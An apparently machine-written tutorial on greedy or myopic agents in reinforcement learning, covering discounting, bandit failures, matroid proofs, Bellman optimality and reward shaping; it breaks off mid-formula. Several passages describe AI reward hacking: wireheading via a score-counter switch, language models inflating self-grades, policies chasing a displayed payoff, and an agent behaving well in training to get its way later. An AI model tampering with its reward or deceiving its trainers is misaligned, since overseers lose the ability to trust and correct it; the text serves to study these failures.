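# Greedy agents that maximise immediate score: what they cannot do, and why the score must contain the foresight

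## What a greedy agent is

At each step, a greedy agent takes the action that scores highest at that step and gives no weight to later scores. Computer scientists use the word "greedy" for any procedure that picks the best option now without considering whether that choice rules out a better one later. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning where programs learn to act from numerical rewards, the more common word is "myopic".

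Engineers mostly treat greedy agents as a warning, because such an agent will pass up a large reward tomorrow for a small one today. Some AI safety researchers have hoped to make use of this defect. *Reduced instrumental incentives*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent that considers only how best to answer the current question. Such an agent might lack instrumental incentives, meaning reasons to gather resources or influence now because they would be useful later.

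### The rule

An agent interacts with its environment in steps. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes one of the actions available in that state, and it receives a numerical score for it, called the reward in reinforcement learning. The environment then moves to a new state and the next step begins. In chess, the state is the position and an action is a move. For a robot arm, the state might be the angles of its joints, and an action a set of voltages for its motors. In the idealised textbook case, the state contains everything about the past that affects the future.

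Write $R(s, a)$ for the score to expect at once from action $a$ in state $s$. The greedy rule is then

$$a_t = \arg\max_a R(s_t, a)$$

where "argmax" means the action for which the quantity is largest, with ties broken arbitrarily. The next state appears nowhere in the formula. Two actions with the same immediate score are equal under the rule, even if one of them leads to a fortune and the other to ruin.

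Grid2Op, a software package for simulating power grid control, includes a class of agents that follow this rule almost exactly. They simulate every action in a given set and take the one with the highest simulated reward. Greedy choice can therefore require a fair amount of computation, since the agent must determine the immediate score before it acts.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent maximises something larger, the discounted sum of all the scores to come:

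$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the score for the action at step $t$, and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the weight of a score one step later. With γ = 0.9, a score of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step from now and as about 3.5 if it comes ten steps from now. With γ = 0, every term after the first disappears. What remains is $r_t$, and maximising the sum is the same thing as following the greedy rule. Another way to put it is that the agent's horizon, the number of steps that count in its choice, is one. (Some authors call γ the discount rate. When *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on whether short-sighted agents would be safe, speaks of agents with a discount rate of zero, it means agents that ignore the future. An economist would read the same phrase as describing agents that count the future in full.)

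A greedy agent has a discount factor γ of 0. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, remarks that researchers rarely use this value and usually dismiss it as myopic, and then asks whether a γ of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ would be any better. Suppose an agent can either stay where it is and collect a tiny score ε at every step, or walk H steps for nothing to a place where it scores 1 at every step for ever. Staying is worth ε/(1 − γ) and walking is worth γ^H/(1 − γ), so the agent stays whenever ε is greater than γ^H. If ε is 0.01 and the walk takes 100 steps, it stays for every γ below about 0.955, including the usual choice, which Denis gives as about 0.9. Denis therefore calls a discount factor myopic if it is below the threshold above which the same policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) is best for every γ less than 1.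 Myopia in this sense is a matter of degree, and the greedy agent is the extreme case.

Denis also gives the example of a child who eats candy before bed. With γ = 0, the child is acting optimally. The parent objects that the child will sleep badly and be fussy the next day, but setting γ = 0 removes those consequences from the sum. A greedy agent that ignores a large later consequence has made no mistake by its own measure, and only a judge with a longer horizon would call the choice bad.

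### Value, and where scores come from

A score measures how good an action is at once. A value measures how good it is in the long run. The state value, V, is the discounted total score to expect from a state onwards. The action value, Q, is the discounted total to expect after taking a particular action in that state. Both depend on how the agent plays afterwards, and a star (V*, Q*) marks the assumption that it plays as well as possible. A simple equation ties the two together:

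$$Q^*(s, a) = R(s, a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V^*(s')]$$

where $s'$ is the state that the action leads to and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the possible outcomes. A chess position one move from checkmate has earned no points yet and has a high V*. Set γ to 0 and the second term drops out, so that for a greedy agent the value of an action simply is its score.

Values are much harder to obtain than scores. An agent can estimate them from long experience or use lookahead (also called search), which means working out what would follow from an action, over one or more steps, before choosing it. The Grid2Op agent looks one step ahead and considers only the first score. A chess program that searches ten moves deep does the same kind of calculation over many more steps.

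The evaluator is whatever produces the score, whether a formula, a sensor, a learned model or a person. A person can score an action the moment it happens by the consequences they expect from it, even if those consequences may be years away. This kind of score is called approval feedback. Designers can make an agent's training short-sighted as well as its choices. In one-step training, often called myopic training, only an action's own immediate score reinforces that action. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes this from what it calls myopic cognition, which concerns what the finished system is actually maximising. One-step training might produce a fully greedy system, but it does not guarantee one.

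If a physical or computational process produces the score, an agent can in principle wirehead, which means raising the score by interfering with how it is produced or observed instead of doing the task. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) lists wireheading among the standard reasons for regarding reinforcement learning as unsafe, along with "delusion boxes", imagined devices that let an agent feed itself whatever observations it likes. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) studies language models whose grades for their own work feed into their reward, so they can raise the reward by inflating the grade instead of improving the work. Cutting the link between grade and reward reduced the inflation, though the models could still be somewhat overconfident.

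### Four uses of one word

"Greedy" turns up in the literature with at least four meanings, and arguments about greedy agents go wrong quickly when they slide between them.

The plainest meaning is the one given so far: maximising the raw immediate score.

Textbooks more often use "greedy" for an agent that maximises a learned estimate of long-run value. This agent also takes the action with the highest number, but the number is an estimate of Q, which includes later scores. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on what reinforcement learning does to the systems it trains, explains how later scores enter the estimate in value iteration. This procedure keeps a table with one estimate for each state and repeatedly updates each entry from those of the neighbouring states. If a distant state has a huge reward, the states next to it gain value, then the states next to those, until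 states many steps away have gained value too. An agent that uses the finished table applies the same argmax as before and compares only the states one step ahead, but it still heads for the distant reward because the values it compares already include it.

A third usage concerns exploration rather than foresight. In problems where the agent must discover by trial which action scores highest on average, "greedy" describes an agent that never explores and always repeats whatever has looked best so far. *Greedy Strategies* explains that a few unlucky early samples can make the best action look worse than a mediocre one. The agent then sticks to the mediocre action and never gathers the data that would correct the mistake. In a standard test with 2,000 randomly generated problems of ten actions each, such an agent found the best action in only about a third of the problems and earned roughly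 1 point per step, when 1.55 was possible. It did poorly because it didn't know the actions' average scores. Each action in that test affects only its own score, so there is nothing to plan for, and an agent with γ = 0 that knew those averages would choose perfectly. An agent with γ = 0.99 can still be greedy in this sense if it never explores.

People who work with language models use "greedy" in another sense. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and "greedy decoding" means always choosing the most probable token. This can miss the most probable text. Suppose one opening token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation 0.3, while another opening has probability 0.4 and a continuation of 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses the first opening and produces a pair with probability 0.18, although the other pair has probability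 0.36. This resembles the short-sighted agent's mistake, but the probability of a text may have little to do with how well it serves anyone's purpose, and a model that decodes greedily can still write a ten-year plan.

From here on, "greedy" on its own means maximising the raw immediate score. Choosing by a learned value follows the same rule with a better score. The term does not refer here to failing to explore or to decoding by picking the most likely token.

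### The coin, the key and the switch

One small game is enough to show the greedy rule at work. At the start the agent has three actions to choose from.

| Action | Score now | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Take the coin | 1 | The game ends |
| Fetch the key | 0 | The key opens a chest worth 10 at the next step, then the game ends |
| Flip the switch on the score counter | 0 | The counter adds 100 at every later step |

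The coin and the chest are legitimate ways to score points. Using the switch is wireheading, because it adds points to the counter without the agent doing anything useful. Suppose too that the agent has a complete and correct description of the game, including the chest and the switch, so it has nothing to discover.

The raw scores of the first step are 1, 0 and 0, so the agent takes the coin and the game ends with a total of 1. The rule multiplies both the 10 in the chest and the 100s on the counter by zero, which is why the agent both misses the chest and leaves the counter alone. An agent with γ = 0.9 would value the three actions at 1, 9 and 900 and flip the switch.

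The agent leaves the switch alone because the coin scores more immediately, not because the agent is honest. The rule contains no penalty for tampering, so without the coin, the key and the switch would tie at 0 and the choice between them would be arbitrary. If the switch gave its reward immediately, the agent would flip it.

Real systems increasingly work with some version of their score in view, such as a balance or a dashboard, though they have no switch marked "100 points". *Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) studies the effect of reinforcement learning under these conditions in a synthetic test environment called MoneyWorld. The trained policies pursued the displayed payoff at the expense of the real task, did the same in domains they had not been trained on, and changed their behaviour to follow the display when the researchers rewrote it. Policies that had never seen the display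 stayed honest. The parallel with the switch is only partial, because these policies pursued a displayed number and did not break into the mechanism behind it, but the result makes the switch seem less contrived.

### Three claims

People who discuss greedy agents tend to make three claims, and the coin game illustrates two of them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written mostly at the AI company DeepMind, comes close to stating all three within a few paragraphs.

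A greedy agent cannot plan. In the words of the agenda, myopic agents are "not incentivized to execute long-term plans", nor to accept a loss now for a later gain. A greedy agent can't get even the chest, which takes a plan of only two actions. But in tasks where each action affects only its own score, a greedy agent loses no score by failing to plan.

The safety claim is that a greedy agent is immune to some wireheading. Leike and colleagues say only that such agents might be less prone to certain kinds of misbehaviour, since these may take several steps to pay off. *Open Problems with Myopia* makes a similar argument about deception, using a button that gives +1 now and −10 in the next episode. An agent that doesn't press it gives up reward now for more reward later, which is how the essay pictures a system that behaves well in training in order to get its way afterwards. A greedy agent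 always presses the button, which in this case is what its designers want. The immunity is only partial, and the same essay warns that myopic agents still have an incentive to tamper with the physical machinery of their reward.

The last claim is that greedy agents extend poorly to messy environments, meaning those that are partly observed, open-ended, slow to show consequences and without a natural unit of action. The coin game has none of these features. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, describes a real world whose workings change over time, where nobody can go back and try again and the latest observation never contains everything that matters. Majeed adds that many of the tasks people manage in it require long-term planning. If the agent doesn't plan, whoever supplies the score has to plan instead. Leike and colleagues describe this as putting the burden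 of credit assignment on the user, who must work out which actions deserve credit for an eventual outcome and also watch for long-term harm. This is easy in the coin game, since anyone who knows about the chest can award a few points for fetching the key. If the agent ran a business, somebody would need to score each email as it was sent.

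## Proofs of what a greedy agent cannot do

A greedy agent loses nothing by ignoring the future if its actions don't affect the situations it will face later. Most proofs that greedy agents fail use problems where this condition doesn't hold.

### Where greed is optimal

The clearest case is prediction. Suppose a forecaster announces each evening whether it will rain the next day and pays a penalty for every mistake. The expected total over $n$ days is

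$$L_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}[\ell(x_t, y_t)]$$

where $x_t$ is the weather, $y_t$ the forecast and $\ell$ the penalty. The weather doesn't respond to forecasts, so each forecast affects only one term of the sum. A forecaster who makes every term as small as possible also makes the total as small as possible. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a paper on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns to act in any computable environment, gives the general result. A predictor that knows the true probabilities and minimises the expected loss of each prediction also has the lowest expected total. The paper uses the word "passive" for environments that the agent's output does not influence.

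One-shot choices are simpler still, because nothing comes afterwards. A long series of unconnected choices is just as simple. For example, a website that shows one article to each visitor can choose for each visitor separately, provided that it knows how likely they are to click on each article and that its choices don't affect who visits next.

Greedy choices can also be optimal when they constrain one another. A company that wants to link a group of towns by cable as cheaply as possible can repeatedly lay the cheapest remaining cable that doesn't close a loop. Each cable rules out some later ones, but the finished network is still the cheapest possible. This works because the sets of cables without loops form a matroid, which is a collection of permitted sets with two properties. Every subset of a permitted set is also permitted, and a smaller permitted set can always gain some element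 of a larger one and remain permitted.

The mathematician Jack Edmonds proved that the greedy rule finds the best permitted set in any matroid. The proof compares the greedy choices, in order, with the elements of a rival permitted set, listed from best to worst. Suppose the rival's $k$-th element is better than the $k$-th greedy choice. The rival's first $k$ elements outnumber the first $k-1$ greedy choices, so by the second property one of them could have been added to those choices. That element is at least as good as the rival's $k$-th, so it is better than the element the greedy rule took at step $k$. This contradicts the rule, which takes the best element it can add at each step. If the second property fails, some assignment of weights defeats the greedy rule.

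In a wider class of problems, a greedy algorithm can miss the optimum but is guaranteed a fixed fraction of it. One example is placing $k$ sensors in a building to cover as much floor as possible. Coverage is monotone, meaning that an extra sensor never reduces it, and submodular, meaning that a sensor adds less the more sensors are already in place. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that for any such function that is zero on the empty set, choosing $k$ elements by adding the most useful one each time achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value. At any stage, adding all $k$ elements of the best set would close the remaining gap to the optimum. Because returns diminish, at least one of them would close at least $1/k$ of the gap on its own, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After $k$ steps the remaining gap is therefore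 at most $(1 - 1/k)^k$ of the original, which is never more than $1/e$.

For example, suppose sensors B and C cover 3 rooms each, with no overlap, and sensor A covers 4 rooms, two of B's and two of C's. With two sensors to place, the greedy rule picks A for 4 rooms and then B or C for one more, making 5. The best pair, B and C, covers 6.

Making change for 6 from coins of 1, 3 and 4 has no such structure. The greedy rule takes the largest coin that fits, which is the 4, and must then add two 1s, using three coins when two 3s would have been enough. It fails because it picks the 4 without taking into account how many coins the remaining 2 will need. With American coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25 cents, the same rule always gives the fewest coins, so whether it works depends on the problem.

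### Delayed gains and traps

A greedy agent's simplest failure is refusing to take a small loss now for a large gain later. If a farmer sows a field, he scores −1 now and 100 at harvest next season. If he leaves it fallow, he scores 0. A greedy agent compares −1 with 0 and leaves the field fallow, just as it passed up the chest in the coin game. An agent with discount factor γ sows whenever 100γ is more than 1, so any γ above 0.01 is enough. The greedy agent would leave the field fallow even if the harvest were worth a million, so there is no upper limit on what it can lose by a single choice.

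Some choices can't be undone. The standard example in the theory of universal agents is the "HeavenHell" problem in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. The agent's first action, 0 or 1, sends it permanently to either heaven, where every reward is 1, or hell, where every reward is 0. There are two versions of the environment, which differ only in which action leads where.

A greedy agent that knows which version it is in chooses heaven, because heaven gives a reward from the first step. But if we change the first step so that the road to hell gives a reward of 1 and the road to heaven gives 0, the agent takes the road to hell, even though it knows where that road leads. Over $m$ steps it collects 1, while an agent that looked further ahead would collect $m - 1$.

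In the original version, the agent doesn't know which of two environments it is in, and whichever action it picks, it would score 0 out of a possible $m$ in one of them. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* concludes that no single agent can do well in both. Planning doesn't help, because the agent has no facts to plan with. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which contains an earlier version of the example, suggests counting the first choice as one wrong decision instead of counting all the rewards the agent lost. Its reason is that the agent had too little information to choose correctly. This defence doesn't apply to the greedy agent in the altered version, because that agent had all the information it needed.

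### Settling on the worse arm

An agent could often get the information it lacks by trying an action. But learning an action's score helps only with later choices, and a greedy agent gives those no weight. It will learn from whatever happens to it, but it won't give up even a little immediate score to learn more. An agent with a γ of 0 therefore fails to explore whenever it has to estimate its scores from experience.

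Researchers study this in the bandit problems described earlier, in which an agent must find the best action by trial. They call the actions "arms", after the levers of slot machines. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) gives an example with two arms. Each pull gives either 1 point or nothing, and the probability of a point is 0.9 for one arm and 0.1 for the other. The agent tries each arm once, then always pulls whichever has the higher average so far.

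| First pull of the better arm | First pull of the worse arm | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.81 | The agent stays with the better arm for ever |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | The agent stays with the worse arm for ever |
| 1 | 1 | 0.09 | A tie, after which the agent usually settles on the better arm |
| 0 | 0 | 0.09 | A tie, after which the agent stays with whichever arm pays first |

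In the unlucky 1% of cases, the better arm has an average of exactly 0. The worse arm has given a point once, so its average will fall towards 0.1 but never reach 0. The agent therefore never tries the better arm again. It earns 0.1 points per step on average when it could earn 0.9. The loss of 0.8 points per step adds up to 8,000 points over 10,000 steps and keeps growing at the same rate. The agent can also get stuck when the two averages tie at 0, so the chance of getting stuck is at least 1%.

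*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows that this problem extends well beyond crude learners and badly chosen pairs of arms. Its agent knows a finite list of possible payout tables, one of which is true. In each round, the agent finds the table that best fits the payouts so far and pulls the best arm in that table. Whether the agent succeeds depends on whether the list contains a "decoy", a false table whose best arm is actually inferior but which gives the correct payout for that arm.

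In the example above, a decoy could be a table that gives the two arms averages of 0.05 and 0.1 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. Once the agent believes this table, it pulls the second arm, and the payouts average 0.1 as expected. It never pulls the first arm again, so it never discovers that the 0.05 is wrong. Slivkins and colleagues prove that if a decoy exists and the agent starts with one sample of each arm, there is a positive probability that it will forever pull the arm that looks best under the decoy. Its expected loss therefore grows in proportion to time. If there is no decoy, the loss grows only with the logarithm of time.

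Sometimes background knowledge removes every decoy. If the agent knew that the two averages add up to 1, it could infer from one arm paying 0.1 that the other pays 0.9. The greedy algorithm succeeds on such problems, but Slivkins and colleagues argue that they are so easy that nearly any reasonable algorithm would. For several commonly studied families of bandit problems, including those where payouts are a linear function of the arm's features, they find that the greedy algorithm fails on almost every instance. By failure they mean that it has some chance of getting permanently stuck. That chance may be very small, since the lower bound they prove for it shrinks exponentially as the number of arms grows or as the differences between the tables get smaller.

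### When the world does the exploring

In one known exception, variety in the agent's circumstances replaces deliberate exploration. Suppose a shop recommends one product to each customer, and a product's appeal is a weighted sum of the customer's characteristics, with unknown weights. After some unlucky early sales, the shop underrates one product. An unusual customer may eventually arrive for whom that product still looks best. The shop recommends it only to maximise its immediate score, but the result improves its estimate of the weights, which also apply to other customers.

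This takes both varied customers and a simple formula that lets the agent apply what it learns from one customer to the next. Slivkins and colleagues find that a greedy agent succeeds in the linear case if the contexts (here, the customers) are diverse enough, but can fail if they vary in only a few dimensions. If the agent knows only that similar contexts and arms have similar payouts, it fails on almost every instance. Jedor and colleagues doubt that the diversity condition holds in many practical situations. They also mention a large empirical comparison of algorithms for such problems in which the greedy one came a close second, so greedy agents may usually do better than the proofs suggest.

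A large number of arms can have a similar effect. If hundreds of arms are nearly as good as the best, a greedy agent that gives up on many of them after bad luck will still soon find one that keeps giving high rewards. Jedor and colleagues show that over short periods it can beat algorithms that are better in the long run, because those are still exploring. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) bounds the expected total loss of a sequential variant of the greedy algorithm. Under one set of assumptions about how good the arms are, and with more than about $\sqrt{T}$ arms for $T$ rounds, this loss is at most of order $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

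A long horizon doesn't guarantee that an agent will explore either. AIXI maximises the rewards it expects over the future, but those expectations depend on its prior, the beliefs it starts with. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that some priors make it explore too little and bias it permanently. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the best-known example, the "dogmatic prior". The agent starts with a strong belief that if it ever departs from a certain policy, it will receive zero reward forever. As long as that policy yields tolerable rewards, the agent sticks to it and never finds out that the belief is false. The threat of losing all future reward would not deter a greedy agent, but such an agent wouldn't give up any immediate reward to test the belief either.

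### Three propositions about step-wise scores

The bandit results concern agents that don't know what rewards their actions bring. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) remove that uncertainty and ask what goes wrong even when the environment is completely predictable. They focus on agents built on language models and use experiments to support their view that such agents' step-by-step reasoning is a kind of greedy choice. Their three propositions, however, apply to any agent that chooses by a step-wise score.

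The agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises the score $\hat{u}(s, a)$. This score is separate from the reward $\hat{r}$, which the environment returns and whose total measures how well the agent did. Wang and colleagues explicitly do not assume that the score is a good estimate of long-run value.

By **Proposition 3.1**, greedily maximising such a score can be arbitrarily bad. For any state where the score ranks action $a$ above action $b$, any episode length of at least two steps and any number $M$, there is an environment in which the greedy agent gets a total of 0 while the best policy gets at least $M$.

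The proof is by constructing the environment. Actions $a$ and $b$ both give a reward of 0 and lead to different states. Each of those states has only one available action, which gives a reward of 0 after $a$ and $M$ after $b$, and the episode is then effectively over. The agent picks $a$ because it has the higher score, and never gets another choice.

Both opening actions give a reward of 0, so only the score $\hat{u}$ makes the agent choose $a$. An agent that greedily maximised immediate reward would face a tie and might pick $b$ by luck. Raising the immediate reward for $a$ to 0.01 makes this agent choose $a$ too, and it ends with 0.01 instead of $M$.

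**Proposition 3.2** considers an obvious remedy, which is to keep several options open with a beam search. The search keeps up to $B$ partial sequences of actions at a time, ranked by accumulated score. Wang and colleagues prove that for any fixed width $B$ there is an environment in which the search discards the only good sequence after one step. The agent can choose from $B + 1$ decoy actions that score 1 each and one good action that scores 0 but leads to a later reward of $M$. The decoys fill the beam, so the search drops the good action before reaching its reward. A beam wide enough for all $B + 2$ actions would keep it, but one can then build another environment with more decoys.

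**Proposition 3.3** is that a minimal amount of lookahead is enough to escape traps of this kind. The environment is the one from Proposition 3.1. The agent now simulates each action before choosing and adds up the rewards that would follow:

$$\text{Value}(a) = 0 + 0 = 0, \qquad \text{Value}(b) = 0 + M = M$$

It chooses $b$ and gets the best possible total.

The proposition calls this lookahead with $k = 1$, meaning one step beyond the immediate reward, so the sum contains two rewards (a horizon of two). The paper's appendix instead uses $k$ for the number of rewards in the sum, so $k = 1$ there means the immediate reward alone, with no lookahead. Under that definition, an agent with $k = 1$ would find $a$ and $b$ tied, break the tie by the score $\hat{u}$ and enter the trap.

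The appendix also shows that any limited amount of lookahead has traps of its own. In an episode of $H$ steps, an agent that adds up $k$ rewards can fall short of the best total by at least

$$R_{\max} \cdot \left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest single reward and the brackets mean rounding down. The proof strings together a series of choices, each with a reward that arrives one step after the agent stops counting. The agent sees only zeros on both sides, and its score breaks every tie the wrong way. In an episode of 21 steps with rewards of at most 1, an agent that counts one reward can lose 10 points, one that counts three can lose 5, and one that counts nine can still lose 2.

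### How far the propositions reach

The propositions describe worst cases. The proofs fix a score first and then construct an environment where it fails, which shows that no fixed ranking of actions is safe in every environment. Only experiments can determine how often real tasks resemble these constructed environments, and whether language models reason greedily, as the proofs assume.

Wang and colleagues study only environments that have no chance or hidden information and do not change over time, and they assume the agent can evaluate outcomes while it plans. Their negative results also apply to classes that allow chance and hidden information. Such classes still include the simple environments, so a greedy agent's worst case can't improve. Their positive result, Proposition 3.3, may not extend to these classes because it needs an accurate simulation of what each action leads to. An agent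 in the original HeavenHell problem has no such simulation, so looking two or more steps ahead would not help it.

The propositions also depend on the score being unrelated to long-run value. In the environments of Proposition 3.3, a policy that chooses solely by step-wise scores gets nothing only if those scores rank $a$ above $b$, so Wang and colleagues' claim that "any policy" of this kind gets nothing is too strong if taken literally. If the score of an action had to equal the total reward that would follow under the best play, $b$ would score $M$ and $a$ would score 0. The proof would then fail, because it needs $a$ to have the higher score, and an agent that looks no further than the present step would take $b$ and collect $M$.

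## Proofs that a greedy agent can be optimal if its score contains the foresight

An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q* is optimal, even though it never looks past the current step. Q* is the expected discounted total reward from taking an action and then acting optimally.

### Why greed on Q* is optimal

The best total available from a state is the value of the best action there, so $V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s, a)$. Substituting this into the equation that ties Q* to V* gives Bellman's equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

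$$Q^*(s, a) = R(s, a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s', a')\right]$$

Suppose an agent takes the action with the highest Q* at every step. For its first action, $V^*(s_0)$ equals the immediate score plus $\gamma$ times the expected $V^*(s_1)$. The same is true at $s_1$, at $s_2$ and so on, so after $n$ substitutions

$$V^*(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right] + \gamma^n\, \mathbb{E}[V^*(s_n)]$$

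If the scores are bounded and γ is less than 1, the last term shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The rest is the total this agent expects to collect, and it equals $V^*(s_0)$, the most any agent could expect.

In the coin game with γ = 0.9, the coin is worth 1 and the key is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so an agent following the same greedy rule now fetches the key. (This ignores the points from tampering with the counter.) The agent does no more work than before, because the planning was done when the 9 was computed. That calculation had to account for the key opening the chest, the chest holding 10, and the agent opening it one step later. It takes one multiplication in a game this small, but in chess it would take the result of perfect play from every position the agent might move to.

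### The price of an error

Nobody has exact values for chess or for most other tasks, so it matters how much a greedy agent loses when its values are slightly wrong. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, consider an agent that knows the immediate scores and where each action is likely to lead, but has only an estimate of V*. It adds the immediate score of each action to γ times the estimated value of the next state, and takes the action with the highest sum. If the estimate is off by at most ε in every state, the agent's expected total falls short of the best possible by at most

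$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Let $L$ be the agent's loss in the state where it loses most. Suppose the agent takes action $b$ there when $a$ is best. The estimate can be ε too high for the states that $b$ leads to and ε too low for those that $a$ leads to, so $b$ can look as good as $a$ while being worse by up to $2\gamma\varepsilon$. The agent then arrives in a new state, where it can lose at most another $L$, discounted by γ. Therefore $L \le 2\gamma\varepsilon + \gamma L$, and rearranging gives the bound.

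For γ = 0.9 the bound is 18ε, and for γ = 0.99 it is 198ε. It grows with the horizon because the agent can repeat the same mistake at every step. The steps' discounted weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

A two-state example reaches the bound, which *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023), a set of lecture notes, describes as probably loose. It may still be loose for most tasks. In the example, an agent in state A can stay there and lose 1.8 points per step, or move to state B, which scores 0 for the move and 0 at every step afterwards. Both states have a true value of 0, since the agent can leave A at once. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the estimates are +1 for A and −1 for B. Staying then appears to be worth −1.8 + 0.9 = −0.9, the same as moving. An agent that always breaks the tie by staying has a discounted loss of 1.8 × 10 = 18 points, although each estimate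 is off by only 1.

A strictly greedy agent adds nothing to its score, so it would take an estimate of Q* as given, including any errors in the immediate score. Singh and Yee prove a slightly weaker guarantee for that case. Neither guarantee is easy to use in practice, because calculating ε requires knowing the true values. A third version replaces ε with δ, the largest change that one more round of value iteration would make to any entry in the table of estimates.

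| What has a known limit | Greatest possible loss | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error ε in the estimate of V* | 2γε/(1 − γ) | 18ε | 198ε |
| Error ε in the estimate of Q* | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 20ε | 200ε |
| Change δ from one more round of value iteration | 2γδ/(1 − γ)² | 180δ | 19,800δ |

Long horizons also make the values larger, and so probably harder to estimate to within a given ε. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 10 when γ is 0.9, or 100 when γ is 0.99. An error of 1% of that range is 0.1 when γ is 0.9, and the agent loses at most 1.8 of a possible 10. When γ is 0.99, the error is 1 and the bound is 198, which is uninformative because the agent can't lose more than 100 anyway.

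Singh and Yee add that a policy with only a small loss in the discounted total can still be far from succeeding. A chest worth 10 that lies 100 steps away has a present value of about 0.0003 when γ is 0.9. An estimate accurate to within 0.001 may not distinguish a route that reaches the chest from one that never does.

### Adding foresight without changing the goal

An agent that scores only at the end of a long task learns slowly, so designers often add points for progress, a practice known as reward shaping. It can backfire. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that gets points for touching the ball. The agent might learn to touch the ball, let go of it and touch it again instead of trying to win.

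*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) works through a similar case with numbers. A cyclist loses 1 point for every move and gains 100 at the destination, and the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. A move forward now scores 2 and a move back scores −1, so the cyclist gains 1 point from each such pair of moves and never needs to arrive. Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but did not penalise it for cycling away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point.

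The remedy is to charge the agent for moving away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state much as a map assigns a height to each place. Whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, they add

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to its score. For the bicycle, which has no discounting, the potential could rise by 3 with each move towards the destination. Going forward then scores 2 and going back scores −4. A round trip costs 2 points, exactly as it did without the bonus.

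The additions still cancel with discounting. Suppose the agent in the coin game can drop the key again, and let Φ be 10 when it holds the key and 0 when it doesn't. With γ = 0.9, picking up the key adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Dropping it on the next step adds 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which is discounted to −9, so the agent gains nothing from picking up the key and dropping it.

The same cancellation runs along any path. The potential of each state appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign of the same weight, when it leaves. After $H$ steps only the two ends remain:

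$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^H \Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the task never ends, γ is less than 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term on the right disappears. Every policy's total then changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. If the task stops after a fixed number of steps, the term $\gamma^H \Phi(s_H)$ remains. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that this term introduces a bias because it depends on where the agent ends up. Setting the potential of every final state to 0 removes the bias.

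Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further knowledge of the environment, the designer can only be sure of keeping the optimal policies the same if the bonus is a difference of potentials.

This guarantee holds for any potential, including a useless one. The best choice is Φ = V*, because the shaped score of an action is then

$$R(s, a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V^*(s')] - V^*(s) = Q^*(s, a) - V^*(s)$$

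This quantity, the optimal advantage, measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. In every state, the best action scores 0 and worse actions score less. In the coin game, V* is 9 in the starting state and 10 when the agent holds the key. Fetching the key scores 0 + 9 − 9 = 0, taking the coin scores 1 + 0 − 9 = −8, and opening the chest scores 10 + 0 − 10 = 0.

A greedy agent with these scores fetches the key and opens the chest. Looking further ahead would not change its choice, because the best possible total from any state is also 0, and the only way to get it is to score 0 at every step. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) proves that in any task where the best score in every state is 0, the greedy action is optimal, so a horizon of one is enough, and γ does not affect which policies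 are optimal.

An ordinary learning agent doesn't automatically benefit from this. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent with the original discount factor will still explore as if it had to work out the distant consequences for itself. They therefore lower the discount factor and put a guess $h$ at V* into the score:

$$\tilde{r}(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1 - \lambda)\gamma\, \mathbb{E}[h(s')], \qquad \tilde{\gamma} = \lambda\gamma$$

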